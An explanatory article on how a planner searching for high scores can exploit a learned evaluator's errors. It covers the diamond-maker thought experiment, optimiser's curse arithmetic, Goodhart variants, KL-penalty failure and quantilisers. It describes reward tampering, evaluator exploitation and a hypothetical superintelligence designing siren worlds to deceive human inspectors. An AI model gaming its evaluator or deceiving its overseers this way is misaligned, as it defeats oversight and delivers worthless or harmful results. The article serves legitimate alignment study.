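# Adversarial superstimuli: how a search for plans can exploit a learned evaluator's concepts

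## What an adversarial superstimulus is and where the idea comes from

An AI system can choose what to do by having one part propose options and another part rate them, then carrying out the option with the highest rating. A programmer can write the rating rule by hand for noughts and crosses, but nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer" or "a good outcome", so developers train a neural network to do the rating from examples that people have labelled. An adversarial superstimulus is an option that such a network rates extremely highly, possibly higher than any good option could be rated, even though it has little of the quality that the developers wanted the rating to measure. In AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, the main concern is that a system that searches hard enough for high ratings may end up choosing these options simply because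 they have the highest ratings.

The usual example is an agent whose designers want it to make diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* explains that diamonds let one ask whether designers can give an AI a chosen goal at all, without first settling what kind of future people want. In this example, it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone, as long as it makes real diamonds rather than some proxy for them.

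The agent has three parts. A *planner* generates candidate plans and picks among them. A learned *world model* predicts the future that each plan would lead to. An *evaluator* scores that future. The agent's network contains a pattern of activity that stands for diamonds (its *concept representation* of them), and in this example the score is just how strongly that pattern fires. More diamonds in the predicted future make the pattern fire more strongly, which raises the score. This works for the sort of plan a person would think of. Building a factory for synthetic diamonds scores higher than buying one ring, and both score higher than a week at the beach.

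Write p for a plan, W(p) for the future that the world model predicts from it, and E for the evaluator. The planner then looks for

p* = arg max E(W(p)), taken over all the plans p that it can consider.

The *true value* V(p), here the number of diamonds the plan would really produce, does not appear in that line. The designers are relying on E(W(p)) and V(p) to rise together, and their evidence for this comes from the futures the network was trained on. Some other arrangement of matter, glittering and faceted but not made of carbon, might activate the diamond pattern several times as strongly as a real stone does. If a plan leads to a lot of that material, the planner picks it and the agent makes hardly any diamonds, even though the planner and the world model have both worked perfectly.

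Other diamond evaluators fail in other ways. A hand-written formula that counts diamond crystals a hundred years from now might favour a plan that makes many of them appear just for that date, or a plan whose results the world model overestimates. A panel of people who deliberate for centuries about each plan might be confused or manipulated by something in one of the plans. With all of these evaluators, including the learned one, a wide search tends to find plans whose scores are too high (decision theorists know a version of this as the optimiser's curse). The learned evaluator is the only one whose excess comes from a learned concept firing on something that is not an instance of it.

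### Small changes and open-ended searches

The name combines two older terms. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a network misjudge it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, gives the standard description, in which small changes to an image lead a vision model to mistake, say, a school bus for an ostrich. Attackers find these changes with the same mathematics used to train networks. In training, an engineer calculates how the network's error changes with each of its internal weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the error changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error, while keeping the altered image x′ within a small distance ε of the original x. The term *superstimulus* comes from the study of animal behaviour,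 where Niko Tinbergen and others found that an artificial object can provoke a response more strongly than the natural thing the response is for.

A planner has nothing like this distance limit, so the closer analogue is activation maximisation, a technique for finding out what a part of a network responds to. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) defines it as a search for x* = arg max f(x), where f(x) is the activation of a chosen unit and the network's weights stay frozen. The search changes the pixels by following the gradient uphill. It has no original picture to stay close to, and the formula doesn't require the result to look like anything recognisable.

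Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran such a search on a network that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to images and video. They started with a blank specification of a still image and adjusted it over 3,000 steps to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds preferentially to faces, while holding down the average predicted response of the rest of the cortex. The best image reached a predicted activation of about 0.34, roughly four times the 0.08 predicted for a photograph of a real face. That comparison uses a single portrait, and both figures are the network's predictions, not measurements from a person in a scanner. The best image has recognisable eyes, a nose and a mouth. When Bladon and Bent allowed the search to use colour, it added a fine high-frequency texture on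 top of the face, which raised the score slightly and which they regard as an adversarial component.

That mixture shows that an input can score higher than every natural instance and still be partly right, so a diamond-maker need not produce pure nonsense. Whether there is a problem depends on how much true value the highest-scoring inputs retain, not on whether they score higher than the natural instances.

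Evidence about adversarial examples therefore does not apply directly to planners. A network might withstand every small change to a photograph and still give its highest score to something that isn't a photograph. Or it might have many flaws that only an attacker would find, because an attacker looks for mistakes, and still give its highest score to a real diamond. A planner is also more constrained than a search over pixels in one respect, since it can only show the evaluator futures that its world model predicts from some sequence of actions. A pattern that would activate the diamond concept very strongly is harmless if no plan leads to it or seems to lead to it.

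### Two failures that look similar

An agent could also get a high score without diamonds by breaking into its own computer and writing an enormous number where the score is stored. Alignment researchers call this reward tampering. An adversarial superstimulus is a bad plan that wins because the evaluator itself returns a high score for it. This can happen even if the agent can't tamper with the evaluator, or if the evaluator is a mathematical function with no hardware of its own to attack, so securing the computer doesn't prevent it.

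The other related idea is the AI that understands what people want and does not care. An agent clever enough to remake the world would probably know that glittering not-quite-diamonds are not what anyone meant, because its world model has to predict people, including what they mean by "diamond". People often raise this as an objection, but the knowledge affects the choice of plan only if the evaluator uses it. In that sense, the agent does know and does not care. It differs from an agent built to make paperclips in how the failure arises. The paperclip-maker's goal was wrong from the beginning, even if its concept of paperclips is excellent, whereas the diamond-maker's designers pointed it at the right concept, and the search then found plans whose results fit the learned concept without being diamonds.

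### The dispute over smiling faces

The argument predates the neural networks it is now mostly about. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines could first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and engineers could then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face the same way, and whether a superintelligence running on such a network would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

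In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley-faces from human faces. He also thought the scenario contradicted itself, since it required an AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too unintelligent to make a distinction obvious to any person.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* in 2008. He imagines training data in which the positive examples are three smiles and the negative ones are a frown, a cat, a boat and a car, each possibly repeated. Later the system encounters a molecular smiley-face. One way of classifying things groups it with the smiles and another groups it with the cats and boats, and both fit every label in the training data. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. No realistic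 number of labels narrows these down to one, so the result depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others. He illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about an army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It got all 100 of its held-back test photographs right but failed at the Pentagon, because the tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days.

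Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails once we separate the world model from the evaluator, because the system may be fully able to tell the two kinds of face apart and still score them alike. He was right, though, that a network trained on labelled examples of both will learn the difference, so the remaining dispute is about cases that nobody thought to label. For those cases, Yudkowsky's counting argument shows only that the data *permit* the bad generalisation. Whether training is likely to produce it depends on how real networks generalise, and they have generalised better than the tone of the essay suggests. Image generators, for example, consistently draw faces with nostrils. The standard rejoinder is that a generator produces *typical* faces, while a planner searches for whatever a face-scorer rates highest, which is a much harsher test of the same knowledge.

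The essay's molecular smiley-face differs from the later form of the superstimulus in two ways. First, it only has to *count* as a smile. An AI would choose it because it is small and takes few resources to make, so a galaxy can hold a great many, whereas the AI can choose the false diamond because each one scores higher than a real diamond. Second, Yudkowsky adds that a flawless concept of smiling would not have helped, because a powerful enough AI would wire a human face into a permanent grin and make copies. The concept would then cover exactly what the designers intended, but they had chosen smiles as a stand-in for happiness, which smiles represent poorly.

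### From siren worlds to diamonds

A thought experiment from 2014 puts a human inspector in the evaluator's place. In it, a malevolent superintelligence can only design possible future worlds and submit them for approval. It would design a *siren world*, which is irresistible on inspection but horrible in the places the inspector never checks. There would be many such places, because a whole future is vastly more complicated than any procedure for checking it.

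The siren world is a possible future even if no superintelligence sets out to build it, so an unrestricted search for the world that best passes inspection can still find it. The search may equally find *marketing worlds*, which hide nothing in particular but whose every feature serves to impress the inspector. A world that people merely enjoyed living in would use its resources differently, and so might rank lower. Most worlds near the top of the ranking may therefore not be good, even if hiding misery on that scale takes many resources and being happy is easier than faking it. Further rounds of inspection do not obviously help, since the search then favours worlds that pass all of them. The argument assumes that the worlds that seem best are not the ones that are best, and the thought experiment gives no way to test this.

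The example of a diamond-making AI that scores plans by how strongly they activate its own diamond concept dates from 2022. In 2008, the difficulty seemed to be that human values are subtle, with boundaries that depend on considerations no training set contains. A diamond is much simpler, since it is carbon atoms in a particular lattice. If a search can find plans that fool even a learned concept of diamond, then the complexity of human values is at most part of the cause, and choosing a simpler goal will not remove the problem.

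This brought the subject close to ordinary research on adversarial examples. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. By 2024 the debate included the more hopeful possibility that the training methods that make image classifiers more robust might do the same for evaluators. Even an evaluator that is right on almost all natural inputs is risky to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones, so much depends on how robust training can make it.

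### What the literature calls it

The problem has no agreed name. Alignment writers mostly speak of adversarial inputs to a grader or a reward model. Some say "squiggles", after the odd kinks in a learned function that such inputs expose. Others treat the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They distinguish *extremal* cases, where a proxy holds over the ordinary range but fails far outside it, from *adversarial* ones, where another agent exploits the proxy on purpose. The diamond-maker is closer to the extremal kind. Its planner searches for high-scoring plans and need not intend to fool anybody, so "adversarial" overstates the hostility.

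"Adversarial superstimulus" does not seem to be an established term in alignment. Bladon and Bent use "adversarial super-stimuli" for their optimised images, which involve no agent or plan. The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* warns of "manipulative superstimuli" that could work on the human brain, so the evaluator under attack is a person.

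## How search selects an evaluator's errors, and what weaker search changes

We can write the score that an evaluator gives a plan p as

S(p) = V(p) + X(p),

where V is the plan's true value and X is the evaluator's error. The designers may have checked that the error averages zero over ordinary plans. The planner, however, picks the plan with the highest S. Since a plan can get a high S from a high V or from a high X, the winner usually has some of both, and its score is too high. This is the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described for analysts who rank alternatives by estimated value.

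The simplest case in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options, all worth zero. The estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, according to the paper, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations.

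In the general proof, the winner is the option with the highest estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the option that is really best. The best option's estimate is right on average, so the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value. No option, including the winner, has a higher true value than that. The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best exact, even though each option's estimate is unbiased.

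The curse is milder when one option is clearly better than the others, though less so than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. In this case, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates its value.

### The Bayesian correction

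Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about the true value. The decision-maker starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the score. Suppose that true values are normally distributed across plans with mean μ and variance a, and that errors are independent of them, with mean zero and variance b. The corrected estimate is then

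μ + (S − μ) · a / (a + b).

With μ = 0 and both variances equal to 1, this is S/2, so a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the prior and the error variance are right, the corrected estimate equals the average true value of plans with that score, so the disappointment disappears.

This correction often leaves the decision unchanged. When all the scores are equally noisy, it shrinks them in the same proportion, so the same plan ranks first with a lower expected value. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 6 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 0.6, so it ranks below a score of 4 with an error variance of 1, which shrinks to 2.

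The correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the planner believes that true values have a variance of 4 when it is actually 1, it shrinks a score of 4 to 3.2 instead of 2, and the plans it chooses still turn out worse on average than it expects. Statisticians can estimate a prior from the whole batch of options with a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from a year later both did this. But the planner can estimate only the total variance, a + b, from a batch of scores. To find out how much of that is error, someone has to learn the true value of some of the plans.

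### A rare error that takes over the search

In the example so far, searching harder finds better plans, although their scores overstate the improvement. A small change to the example makes a harder search harmful. Let true value and error again be independent standard normal variables, except that one plan in 10,000 has a true value of 0, the average for all plans, and a score of 20. These few plans represent the glittering material that activates the diamond pattern more strongly than diamonds do. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and don't measure how common it is. The planner draws a number of plans at random and takes the one with the highest score.

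| Plans compared | Chance that a worthless plan wins | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value without the flawed plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.7 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 20.0 | 0.00 | 3.10 |

An ordinary score is the sum of two standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2. For the row with 1,000 plans, the largest of that many standard normals averages 3.24, so the best ordinary score averages about 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is true value. The chance that none of the plans is flawed is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%. A flawed winner contributes nothing, so the expected true value is 2.29 × 0.905, or about 2.07.

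The last column shows the effect of the optimiser's curse alone. The winner is only half as good as it looks, but more search always finds a better plan. When the flawed plans are included, more search helps up to about 1,000 plans. Searching further then loses all of those gains, while the expected score keeps rising.

The Bayesian correction does not help a planner that assumes true values and errors are normally distributed. It shrinks the flawed plans' score of 20 to 10, which still beats every other corrected estimate. A planner whose error model included the flaw would estimate the value of those plans as 0 and reject them, but the designers would have to know about the flaw to include it. If they checked the true value of 1,000 random plans, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no flawed plan. Measuring average accuracy would not reveal the flaw either, because the flawed plans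 raise the evaluator's mean squared error only from about 1 to about 1.04. A wide search will find any region where the error model leaves estimates far too high, including regions that the designers left out of the model because they had never seen them.

### Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the ways in which selecting for a proxy can break its relationship to a goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, the effect in the table's last column, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. No inexact measure can avoid this, but it is fairly benign because the highest-scoring plan still has the highest expected value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning is enough to correct for it.

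Height in basketball illustrates *extremal* Goodhart. A coach who picks players by height alone will do reasonably well within the usual range, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a learned relationship can fail at extremes. It may be a simplification that was accurate enough on the data, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may work differently in the extreme region, so that even a perfect fit to ordinary data fails there. For example, an anemometer can give good readings up to the wind speed it was designed for and systematically low ones above that.

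Limits on which outcomes are possible can produce an extremal failure even without measurement error. Suppose the proxy and the goal are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, but their squares can't add up to more than 25. Outcomes with a proxy value of 3 have an average goal value of about 2.4. At a proxy value of 4.9, the goal cannot exceed 1, and at 5 it must be exactly 0, whatever the correlation. A moderate search therefore improves both, but a search extreme enough to push the proxy to 5 brings the goal back down to 0.

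The flawed plans in the constructed example are also an extremal failure, since half the score is a good estimate of true value at every score except 20. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones. *Embedded Agency* points out that the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases, often with little or no warning.

In an example of *adversarial* Goodhart, a contractor drafts the candidate plans, knowing that the planner will pick by score. He submits only plans for which the evaluator's error and his own profit are both high or both low. His profit is unrelated to the score among plans in general, but when the planner selects high scores from this batch, it tends to select positive errors and therefore high profits. Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this by letting the agent filter options for a high value of its goal multiplied by the error. They treat separately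 the case in which somebody rewards the agent according to the metric and the agent finds easy ways to raise it.

A wide enough search can find the contractor's plans without him if they are already in the search space. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad. It also objects, with less confidence, that the category's definition refers to agents, while the definitions of the other categories refer to statistics.

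Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category, *causal* Goodhart, covers interventions that change how a measure relates to its goal. A teacher who alters test scores is an example, and an agent that overwrites its own reward does much the same thing.

### Why longer plans make the search harder to trust

A planner that can take any of k actions at each of T steps has k^T possible plans. With ten actions per step, there are 1,000 plans of three steps and 100,000 plans of five. In the constructed example, these two counts give the best and worst results in the table, respectively. If the designers made the flaw a thousand times rarer, the planner would run into it again by searching plans three steps longer. This assumes that flawed plans make up the same share of long plans as of short ones, but the share could be higher or lower.

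Real planners use gradients, rules of thumb or learned guesses to move towards high scores, and may examine only a few thousand of an astronomical number of possible plans. Examining fewer plans doesn't make them safer, because a search that climbs directly towards high scores can reach a plan that random sampling would find once in a trillion draws. Estimating the optimisation pressure from the number of plans examined can therefore give a figure that is far too low.

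The same growth limits how much reassurance designers can take from a low test error. *Regret* is the gap between the true value of the best available plan and the true value of the plan the agent chooses. Suppose that the evaluator's average absolute error on test plans is ε, and that the test distribution gives every possible plan a probability of at least m. The sizes of the errors on any two plans then add up to at most ε/m, because larger errors would push the average above ε by themselves. For the planner to prefer a worse plan to the best one, the errors on those two plans must together cover the gap in true value between them. So

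regret ≤ ε/m.

A sufficiently low test error therefore guarantees low regret. But with ten actions and ten steps there are ten billion plans, so m is at most one in ten billion, and guaranteeing a regret below 1 would take an average error below 0.0000000001. At any error designers could realistically reach, some possible evaluators with that error would still lead the planner to a terrible plan. Training might not produce such an evaluator, but the designers would need some reason besides the test error to think so.

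### How much depends on the tail of the error

The flawed plans in the example all have the same large error. More generally, errors vary in size, and the *tail* of their distribution describes how quickly they become rare as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Stock market returns are a familiar example, whereas normal distributions have light tails.

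Most of the theory concerns the way developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train an evaluator called a reward model on people's judgements of answers, and then adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. To stop the model from drifting into answers that the evaluator cannot judge, they charge it for departing from the model they started with. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the new probability of an answer x and Q(x) the original one, the divergence is

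D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as the new model favours answers that the original rarely gave. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, and β sets the strictness of the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the original model's scores have a heavy tail. For any target average score and any nonzero limit on divergence, some model reaches the target within the limit. Their construction picks a very high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average score. The resulting divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of the original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

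Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ and we want to add 10 to the average score. With the threshold at 1,000, the new model gives an answer above the threshold 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats (natural units). With the threshold at a million, it gives one once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. Under an exponential tail, where the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), adding 10 to the average requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

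If the heavy tail comes from the error and true values are light-tailed, the average score can grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the original model's. The new model nearly always behaves like the old one, and its rare extreme answers score highly because of the evaluator's errors. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the term means only that the optimisation achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

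By the same theorem, if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value under the best penalised model grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues show that this contrast between heavy and light tails does not depend on the KL penalty. They also model optimisation as keeping only the options that score above a rising threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed error again leaves true value where it started, and light-tailed error lets it rise without limit.

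These results are about limits, and a search may have to be extremely wide to approach them. In the constructed example, no flawed plan has an error above 20, so the error is light-tailed, and a wide enough search eventually recovers by finding ordinary plans that score more than 20 and have a true value of around 10. Only about one plan in 10^45 is like this. When the search covers between 100,000 and roughly 10^45 plans, the planner picks a worthless plan almost every time.

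Independence is also a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. Suppose the error has a wide normal distribution when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error then averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. But nearly all the extremely high scores come from plans with true values in that range, so no amount of selection will push the expected true value above 1. Some dependence is likely whenever making a plan look good uses up resources that could have made it good, as when a factory spends carbon and energy on glitter that it could have used for diamonds.

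Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the effect of dependence between the goal and the error in two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the goal averages about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is m/2 in the constructed example without its flawed plans. If the goal varies more than the error, this average always rises with m. But the correlation between score and goal within the selected group falls towards zero, so an observer who looked only at the top plans might conclude that the score had stopped working even though those plans were excellent.

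The formula can also give a negative value when a large error tends to cancel the goal. In that case, score and goal are negatively correlated even among ordinary plans, and a modest test would reveal it. If the variables are jointly normal, an evaluator that works in testing keeps working under selection, so the late reversals that worry alignment researchers require some departure from normality.

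In their other case, which is such a departure, the goal is always positive and the error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. Selecting for a high score then selects for a low goal, and in the limit the goal falls to its minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail. In one version, selecting for scores above ten times the smallest possible error reduces the average goal to about a hundredth of its original value. In a version with a lighter tail, it falls to about a thousandth. Which plans have the large errors can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

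Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would require over 13 nats of KL divergence from the chatbot's original distribution and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

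That is mildly encouraging, but the evidence comes from two small models from a few years ago. The search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but does not prove it. Earlier experiments also found that true performance falls when developers optimize hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value explains the discrepancy, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well this kind of training has worked.

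### Quantilisers

Designers who cannot remove an evaluator's errors can still reduce how strongly the search selects for them. An agent might also limit its own search if it can foresee what a wider one would do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the *quantiliser* proposed by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring actions that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original weights.

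Discarding the other actions and rescaling the rest makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So if some actions do harm that the score leaves out, and the harm is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of acting from the base distribution. Picking from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why. Taylor also proves that quantilising is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected harm.

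In the constructed example, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of plans gets an expected true value of about 1.87. One plan in 10,000 is worthless, and all of these plans rank in the top 1%, so the quantiliser has a 1% chance of picking one, 100 times the base rate. Picking from the top 10% gives an expected true value of 1.24 with a 0.1% chance of a worthless plan, and picking from the top 0.1% gives 2.16 with a 10% chance. The top 0.01% contains only worthless plans.

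The right q therefore depends on how bad the flawed plans are. If their true value were −1,000 instead of 0, a random plan would be worth −0.1 on average. A plan from the top 10% would average slightly more, about 0.24, but one from the top 1% would average about −8. Choosing from the top 1% multiplies the risk of a flawed plan by a hundred, which is acceptable only if the original risk was very small. If a flawed plan would be catastrophic, the original risk may not have been small enough.

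### Why a KL penalty is not the same protection

A quantiliser and a KL penalty both keep the planner close to a base distribution, but they behave very differently in the constructed example. Choosing at random from the top 1% has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats, and an expected true value of 1.87. The distribution over plans with the highest average *score* at the same divergence picks a worthless plan 56% of the time and has an expected true value of only 0.21. Changing β raises that value to at most about 0.32, unless β is so small that the search recovers as it did after 10^45 plans.

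The penalised optimum multiplies each plan's original probability by e^(S/β). A plan that scores 20 therefore gets far more extra weight than an excellent ordinary plan that scores 5, and the probability goes to the plans with the most extreme scores. A quantiliser uses only the ranking, so a plan in the top 1% becomes more likely by the same factor whether it scores 4 or 20. The quantiliser also limits how much more likely each plan can become, whereas the KL divergence limits only an average, so a few plans can still become thousands of times more likely.

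Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this makes the problem worse when the error is heavy-tailed. They imagine a model that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme the exploits are. If the divergence is fixed, a model that makes its exploits more extreme must reduce either quality or frequency. Once most of the score comes from exploits, reducing quality lowers the score less than reducing frequency does. They argue this informally and do not prove it.

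Another option is to limit the score. If we cap every score in the example at 4 and pick at random among the plans that reach the cap, the expected true value is about 2.12 and the chance of picking a worthless plan is 4%. This is equivalent to a quantiliser in which the cap sets q. Kwa and colleagues caution that a cap can distort the goal when large values are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

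### Stopping early

The simplest way to weaken a search is to end it sooner. A planner that takes the best of n random plans picks a flawed one at most n times as often as a random draw would, so limiting n works much like limiting 1/q. In the example, the best of 100 plans gives 1.76, slightly less than the top-1% quantiliser gives for the same 1% risk. Stopping at 1,000 plans gives 2.07, which is close to the best this planner can do.

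It is hard to know where to stop, because the score rises both before and after the peak. A score of 20 would stand out here, since the best ordinary plans score around 5. But if the flawed plans scored 6, they would look like unusually good plans and would still beat the best of 10,000 ordinary ones about 90% of the time.

Early stopping therefore needs occasional checks of true value, and designers can find errors with fewer checks if they investigate the plans that win searches instead of random plans. If they run the 1,000-plan search ten times and investigate the ten winners, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one worthless plan. They would have to investigate 10,000 random plans to get the same chance. Checking works only if they can find out what a plan is worth without carrying it out, or can tolerate the harm from carrying out a bad one.

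### Choosing the base distribution

The standard objection to quantilisers is that designers must still find a good base distribution for the guarantee to be useful. If the diamond-maker draws from all possible sequences of motor commands with equal probability, nearly every sequence is aimless twitching that produces no diamonds, even within the top 1%. Getting a useful plan might require a q of one in a trillion, and the bound would then allow the hidden cost to grow a trillionfold.

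Imitating people gives a better starting point, but a very accurate model of a person might predict one action with near certainty, which leaves the quantiliser almost nothing to choose from. If the model is less accurate, the unusual actions in its distribution may reflect the model's mistakes more than anything a person would do. One suggestion is to build the distribution from a measure of impact instead, giving little weight to actions that would change the world a lot. The designers would then have to rely on the impact measure, which a search might also exploit.

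Choosing from the top 1% of what people would do also limits ability, because it gives something like a person's best attempt out of a hundred. This might produce a well-run factory for synthetic diamonds, but probably not a technology that no person would have thought of. Defenders reply that some valuable tasks need only a modest improvement on human performance, and that the guarantee is worth having for these tasks. They add that if the designers know only that hidden harm is low on average under the base distribution, no other method offers a better guarantee for the same expected score.

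That defence suits cases where the designers expect that a plan may be much worse than its score but not much better, and that the people whose behaviour forms the base distribution rarely cause the hidden harm themselves. If the possible loss from any plan is small and bounded, the designers might as well choose the highest-scoring plan. If ordinary actions can have enormous unseen consequences, good or bad, then only plain imitation has a useful bound, and no quantiliser does. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly when actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value.

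Another objection is that an agent that aims for good enough plans might build a second agent that maximises, since this is an effective way to get a high score. A quantiliser's base distribution gives some protection against this. If people would very rarely respond to a task by building an unrestricted maximiser, a quantiliser based on human behaviour will rarely do so either, because it is at most 1/q times as likely as they are to build one. But this protection weakens as q falls, and the base distribution offers little protection if it includes many short computer programs, some of which could be maximisers.

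Quantilising each decision separately also causes trouble. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilising once over complete plans keeps the factor to at most 10, but requires a base distribution over complete plans. The plan as a whole must be ordinary, not just each action, because a series of ordinary purchases can add up to something no customer would have bought.

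The choice of q is less arbitrary if designers can bound the evaluator's error. If they know that at most one plan in 10,000 has a serious flaw and will accept a 1% risk of choosing a flawed plan, then q should be 1%. To establish that bound with 95% confidence by random checks alone, they would need to check about 30,000 plans and find no serious flaws. The bound would apply only to plans drawn from the same distribution.

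It is also unclear how to train a neural network to act as a quantiliser, which Forethought, a research organisation, describes as an open problem in a reply to readers of its newsletter. Developers can get the effect without training by drawing 1,000 answers from a language model and choosing at random among the ten that score highest, but they have to generate 1,000 answers for each one they use.

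## How a network encodes a concept, and which inputs maximise the encoding

One worthless plan in 10,000 can ruin a wide search if the evaluator gives it a score of 20. Whether a trained network would ever give such a score depends on how it encodes the concept it uses to score plans and how it responds to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

### Reading a concept from activations

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the layer's activations. If the list has d numbers, we can treat it as a point h in a space with d dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If v is the direction for diamonds, the strength of the concept for a given input is the dot product

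v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_dh_d,

which is large when h extends a long way in the direction of v. In the diamond-maker, this number is the score.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which two inputs that differ mainly in one concept have activations that differ by a multiple of that concept's direction. A researcher can estimate the diamond direction by averaging the activations for sentences about diamonds and subtracting the average for similar sentences about something else. The paper cites earlier work that found directions for the language of a text, the state of a board game and geographic locations. Moving the activations along such a direction changes the network's output, which suggests that the network uses it. The idea that networks store concepts as directions is still a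 hypothesis, since a network could store some concepts in other ways.

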